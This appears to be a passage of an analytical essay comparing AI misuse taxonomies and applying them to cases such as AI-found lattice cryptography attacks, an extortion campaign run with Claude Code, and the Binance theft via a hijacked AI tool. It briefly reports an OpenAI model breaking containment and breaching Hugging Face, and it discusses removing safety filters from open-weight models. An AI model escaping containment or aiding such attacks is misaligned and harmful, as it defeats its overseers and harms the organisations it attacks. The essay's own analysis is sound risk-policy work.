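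The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK relies on the difficulty of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, not LWE, and the attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's particular lattice. Anthropic wrote that the attack does not affect lattice cryptography in general, so it is not evidence of a flaw in iO.

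Results from November 2026 come closer. Anthropic's AI models found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack works on some versions of LWE that use structured lattices. These have a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes encryption faster but also gives an attacker something to exploit. The attack needs a large quantum computer. When the rank (the number of structured blocks) is fixed, its running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each block. This growth is much slower than exponential.

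The advantage appears only for enormous lattices. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardized schemes use blocks of size 256, 512 or 1,024, which are far too small for the method to help. According to CIRG, the method would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack the smallest versions of two current standards. Separately, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some logic problems are, which led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the refutation tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

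Anthropic reported no improved attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the systems' theoretical foundation. This is mildly good news for iO schemes based on ordinary LWE, but CIRG does not discuss iO, and its assessment does not directly support the security of evasive or all-product LWE. Designers who used structured lattices to make iO faster would also have to consider the new method.

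On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot check whether any iO scheme relies on the same mathematics.

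These discoveries make Critch and Russell's worry about AI much more concrete than it was in 2023, although none of the announcements reports an attack on iO. A model quickly found a weakness in HAWK that specialists had missed for years, and far fewer people have examined all-product LWE than the cryptography in everyday use. A mistake would also be hard to repair, because developers cannot recall copies of Ob(SD) that people have already downloaded, whereas a website can switch to a new encryption standard.

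### Hosted and published models

Many developers avoid the need for obfuscation by never releasing the program. If a company hosts D on its own computers, users send pictures over a network and get descriptions back, but they have no copy to take apart. The company can correct A when it finds a mistake, and it can notice and close an account that submits 3,000 forbidden pictures. Criminals have still used hosted models, but they have to get past a filter that the company controls.

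Users of an open-weight model choose what software to run around it, so they can leave out a separate filter. Obfuscation would let people run Ob(SD) privately on their own computers with the filter still attached. However, researchers could not easily inspect the model or adapt it to new tasks, which would remove much of the reason for publishing parameters. Tamper-resistant training tries to keep the parameters open while making harmful abilities hard to restore. So far, it can increase the effort required to restore them but cannot reliably prevent it.

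## Later misuse frameworks and recorded crimes, 2023 to 2026

The main frameworks for AI misuse that appeared alongside or after Critch and Russell's paper mostly leave out who created the AI. They divide misuse by the harm it does or by what a model can do, which suits decisions such as whether a company should release a model or which risks a government should spend money on.

### States and criminals in one category

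In June 2023, the same month as Critch and Russell's paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divided catastrophic risks into four groups by cause. "Malicious use" covers intentional harm, "AI race" covers competitive pressure, "organizational risks" covers accidents, and "rogue AIs" covers systems that escape human control. Deliberate use of AI for large-scale harm belongs under malicious use, whoever built the AI.

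A fictional example from Hendrycks and colleagues is much easier to classify in their framework than in Critch and Russell's. A biotechnology startup shares a model with approved researchers, and someone leaks it online. An extremist group that has tried for years to engineer a virus uses the leaked model to design one, and millions of people die. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as malicious use. In Critch and Russell's tree, it would be Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the startup expected, unless the extremists, who only downloaded the model, count as its creators.

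Within malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. Treating the two together shows how a remedy for one can worsen the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people makes bioterrorism harder, but it also gives those people the means to watch and control everyone else. A reader who looked only at Type 5 could miss that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues place military competition under the AI race because they think armies may adopt dangerous weapons mainly for fear of falling behind.

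Their remedies for malicious use include screening customers, offering dangerous capabilities only through cloud services, and making developers legally liable for harm they could have prevented. Most of this work falls to developers who never intended harm. The creator therefore still matters in this framework, but as someone who can prevent a crime.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a real case of repurposing. In 2022, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system so that it looked for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The case closely resembles Critch and Russell's example of a therapy program whose goal is changed. But researchers did this, not criminals, and a candidate molecule on a computer is still far from a weapon.

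### Codes for 1,725 risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, including Critch and Russell's. They code the cause of each risk in three ways:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI, or other.
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, or other.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or other.

They also sort the risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domain for malicious actors has three subdomains: disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

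The code "human" does not distinguish a developer from a user or a gang from an army. The timing code helps a little by separating sabotage during development from misuse after release, but it has the same limitation as the rows of Yampolskiy's 2015 table.

Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". By this definition, a company that sells a product it expects to cause pollution causes that pollution intentionally. A search of the database for intentional human harm therefore may not separate willful indifference (Type 4) from criminal weaponization.

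The repository is more useful for checking for overlooked risks. A company can look up the published risks in one domain and see which ones its safeguards address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also recommends the repository to auditors, policymakers and regulators as a common frame of reference. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes the repository's coding scheme among its taxonomies, so researchers can compare predicted risks with the harms that occurred.

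### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for policymakers, with Russell among its senior advisers. It divides malicious use into four areas: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. For each area, it sets out the evidence, the remaining unknowns and the existing countermeasures. It discusses criminals and state-linked attackers together. Unlike Critch and Russell's taxonomy, the four areas are not meant to cover every case, and an armed delivery drone doesn't clearly fit any of them.

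Developers' safety frameworks usually start from capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that such frameworks generally include tests for certain capabilities. It also reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: advanced cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behavior, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

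The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards before releasing new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

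A developer can apply such a threshold without knowing who its customers will be. The test still considers the attacker's skill, but not their allegiance. State weapons programs already employ experts, so a threshold about novices is mainly a precaution against the criminals in Type 5.

Chin characterizes risks along seven dimensions, including intent. He lists measures such as checking customers' identities, disrupting malicious use and protecting models from theft for intentional harm, and better accountability and the investigation of failures for unintentional harm. Intent therefore affects the choice of remedy even in a scheme that leaves out the creator. But the extra dimensions don't always make classification clearer. Chin codes the harm from chemical and biological weapons as largely confined to people directly involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with the release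 of a pathogen.

Sorting by actor helps most after an attack, or when a government already knows its adversary. Police can arrest a gang, whereas a hostile state calls for diplomacy or sanctions. But a developer has to choose safeguards before anyone attacks, and investigators may never identify the attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated content is difficult to trace to the person who made it, especially when that person used an open-weight model.

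### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about the repository's 24 subdomains. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

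For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democratic norms.

On average, the experts gave cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of reaching that level if organizations and governments added no further AI safeguards. The average fell to 12% if organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately left this phrase vague and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different measures, so the nine-percentage-point difference does not estimate the effect of any particular policy.

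The figures summarize opinions and may be too high. Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their knowledge of AI risks, not for their forecasting record, and they cite research in which such specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. Axios simplified the result in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), describing a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although a large enough financial loss would also have counted as catastrophic.

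The 21% is not an estimate for criminal weaponization. As Saeri and colleagues point out, the category ranges from national programs for autonomous weapons to individuals who misuse off-the-shelf tools, and the survey does not separate the two. Fraud has its own subdomain, so the figure also leaves out one of the most common uses of AI in crime.

The experts also rated how responsible different actors were for addressing each risk, giving the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their list of seven kinds of actor did not include attackers. The closest match for many criminals would be "AI user", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as someone who uses or relies on AI "without significant modification". The experts gave users at most moderate ratings for responsibility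 and considered them among the most vulnerable groups. These ratings make sense if they are about who should prevent harm, but Critch and Russell were asking whose actions led to it, which for a crime is a different actor.

### Three cases in three frameworks

The table applies three of the frameworks to an extortion campaign, a theft and Critch and Russell's own drone example. It lists two types under their taxonomy, because the type depends on whether the taxonomy's questions are applied to the AI's original maker or the attacker. All of these types assume societal-scale harm.

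| Case | Critch and Russell: original maker | Critch and Russell: attacker | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude, 2025 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Cyberattacks, or fraud and blackmail | Cyberattacks, or criminal activity |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Type 2, 3 or 4 | Type 6 if the thieves acted for North Korea, otherwise Type 5 | Attacks on AI systems, or cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
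| Delivery drone carrying explosives (fictional) | Type 2, 3 or 4 | Type 5 | Weapons | None of the four areas |

In all three cases, a human deliberately misuses a deployed AI system. Slattery and colleagues' codes for entity, intent and timing would therefore be the same for all three, and only the subject domain would differ.

### Extortion with an unaltered model

In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal used Anthropic's own model without retraining it.

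If the decision tree's questions are asked about Anthropic, the answers lead to Type 4, "willful indifference". The company is a unified group, it expects AI to have a large effect on society, it has warned publicly that AI could do serious harm, and it did not intend the extortion. But "willful indifference" poorly describes a company that looks for such crimes and reports them. The tree has no separate category for creators who foresee misuse, try to prevent it and fail. A competitor that never thought about misuse would be placed in Type 3, "worse than expected", which sounds less blameworthy.

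The harm was probably not societal in scale. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, which falls within "substantial", the middle of five levels in Saeri and colleagues' survey. But the stolen records could have affected many more people than the ransom demands did, so the money alone is not enough to determine the scale of the harm.

Bengio and colleagues describe another intrusion, reported in November 2025, in which Anthropic's models again were used, this time doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. If the tree's questions are about the attackers, the August case is Type 5 and the November case is Type 6. If they are about Anthropic, both are Type 4, and the classification no longer depends on whether the attacker is a criminal or a state.

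Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but their evidence predates December 2025. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A break-in like that cannot be Type 5 if nobody directed it, even if it resembles a crime.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Futurism, reporting that month on Binance's investigation, wrote that the thieves had prepared for months and, among other methods, hijacked an AI tool.

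The theft is Type 6 (state weaponization) if the thieves count as creators and worked under North Korea's direction. If North Korea only tolerated them and took a share, it is probably Type 5 (criminal weaponization). The FBI's accusation supports Type 6, although naming a country does not by itself show how much control its government had. The classification would make little difference to which weaknesses Binance has to fix.

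The thieves also probably do not count as creators, because they hijacked Binance's AI tool rather than making one. The theft fits better in Slattery and colleagues' subdomain for attacks on AI systems, but that subdomain falls under privacy and security, not malicious actors.

Security executive Ori Segal said that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Critch and Russell's tree applies only when AI "precipitates" the harm. The theft therefore belongs in the taxonomy if the tool gave the thieves access they could not have gained otherwise, even if the rest of the plan was conventional. It may not belong if they could have taken the money without the tool.

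The same difficulty affects crime statistics. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organizations in one year, but they judge that AI's contribution to such trends was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They add that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI.

A loss of $6.3 billion is "severe" on Saeri and colleagues' scale, one level below "catastrophic", and would have to be about 16 times as large to pass the $100 billion threshold for that level. Whether it was societal-scale harm in Critch and Russell's sense depends more on whether one company absorbed the loss or it was spread over millions of customers.

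### Drones and terrorism

An attack in January 2018 resembled, in some ways, Critch and Russell's fictional example of an armed delivery drone. Russia's defence ministry said that 13 armed drones, guided by satellite navigation, had flown from rebel-held territory in Syria toward two Russian bases. Navigation software might qualify for Critch and Russell's tree because they meant it to cover harm from "algorithms more broadly", though few people would call such software AI today.

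The drones appeared to be homemade. If the attackers built them and set up their guidance, they were much closer to being creators than someone who attaches a bomb to a commercial drone. The ministry reported no casualties, so the attack did not cause societal-scale harm and falls outside the taxonomy.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, assumes that the first major terrorist attack using AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical means has not yet happened. It makes nine testable predictions about how such an attack might happen and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. It does not cover drones.

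### Small crimes on a large scale

The best evidence of societal-scale harm comes from offenses that each hurt one person. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If the survey is even roughly representative, the number of victims is very large. Most of the offenders presumably acted separately, so their combined harm would fall under Type 1 at the tree's first question.

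The makers of the tools are easier to classify. Bengio and colleagues report that the vast majority of "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, explicitly target women. They also describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks. Someone who builds such a tool for people to abuse creates it and knowingly takes part in the harm. If the harm is widespread and the maker intends it, the case fits Critch and Russell's definition of Type 5 almost exactly, without counting a user as a creator.

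How widespread these crimes are remains uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from collections of individual incidents, and Bengio and colleagues note that many victims do not report the crimes because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.
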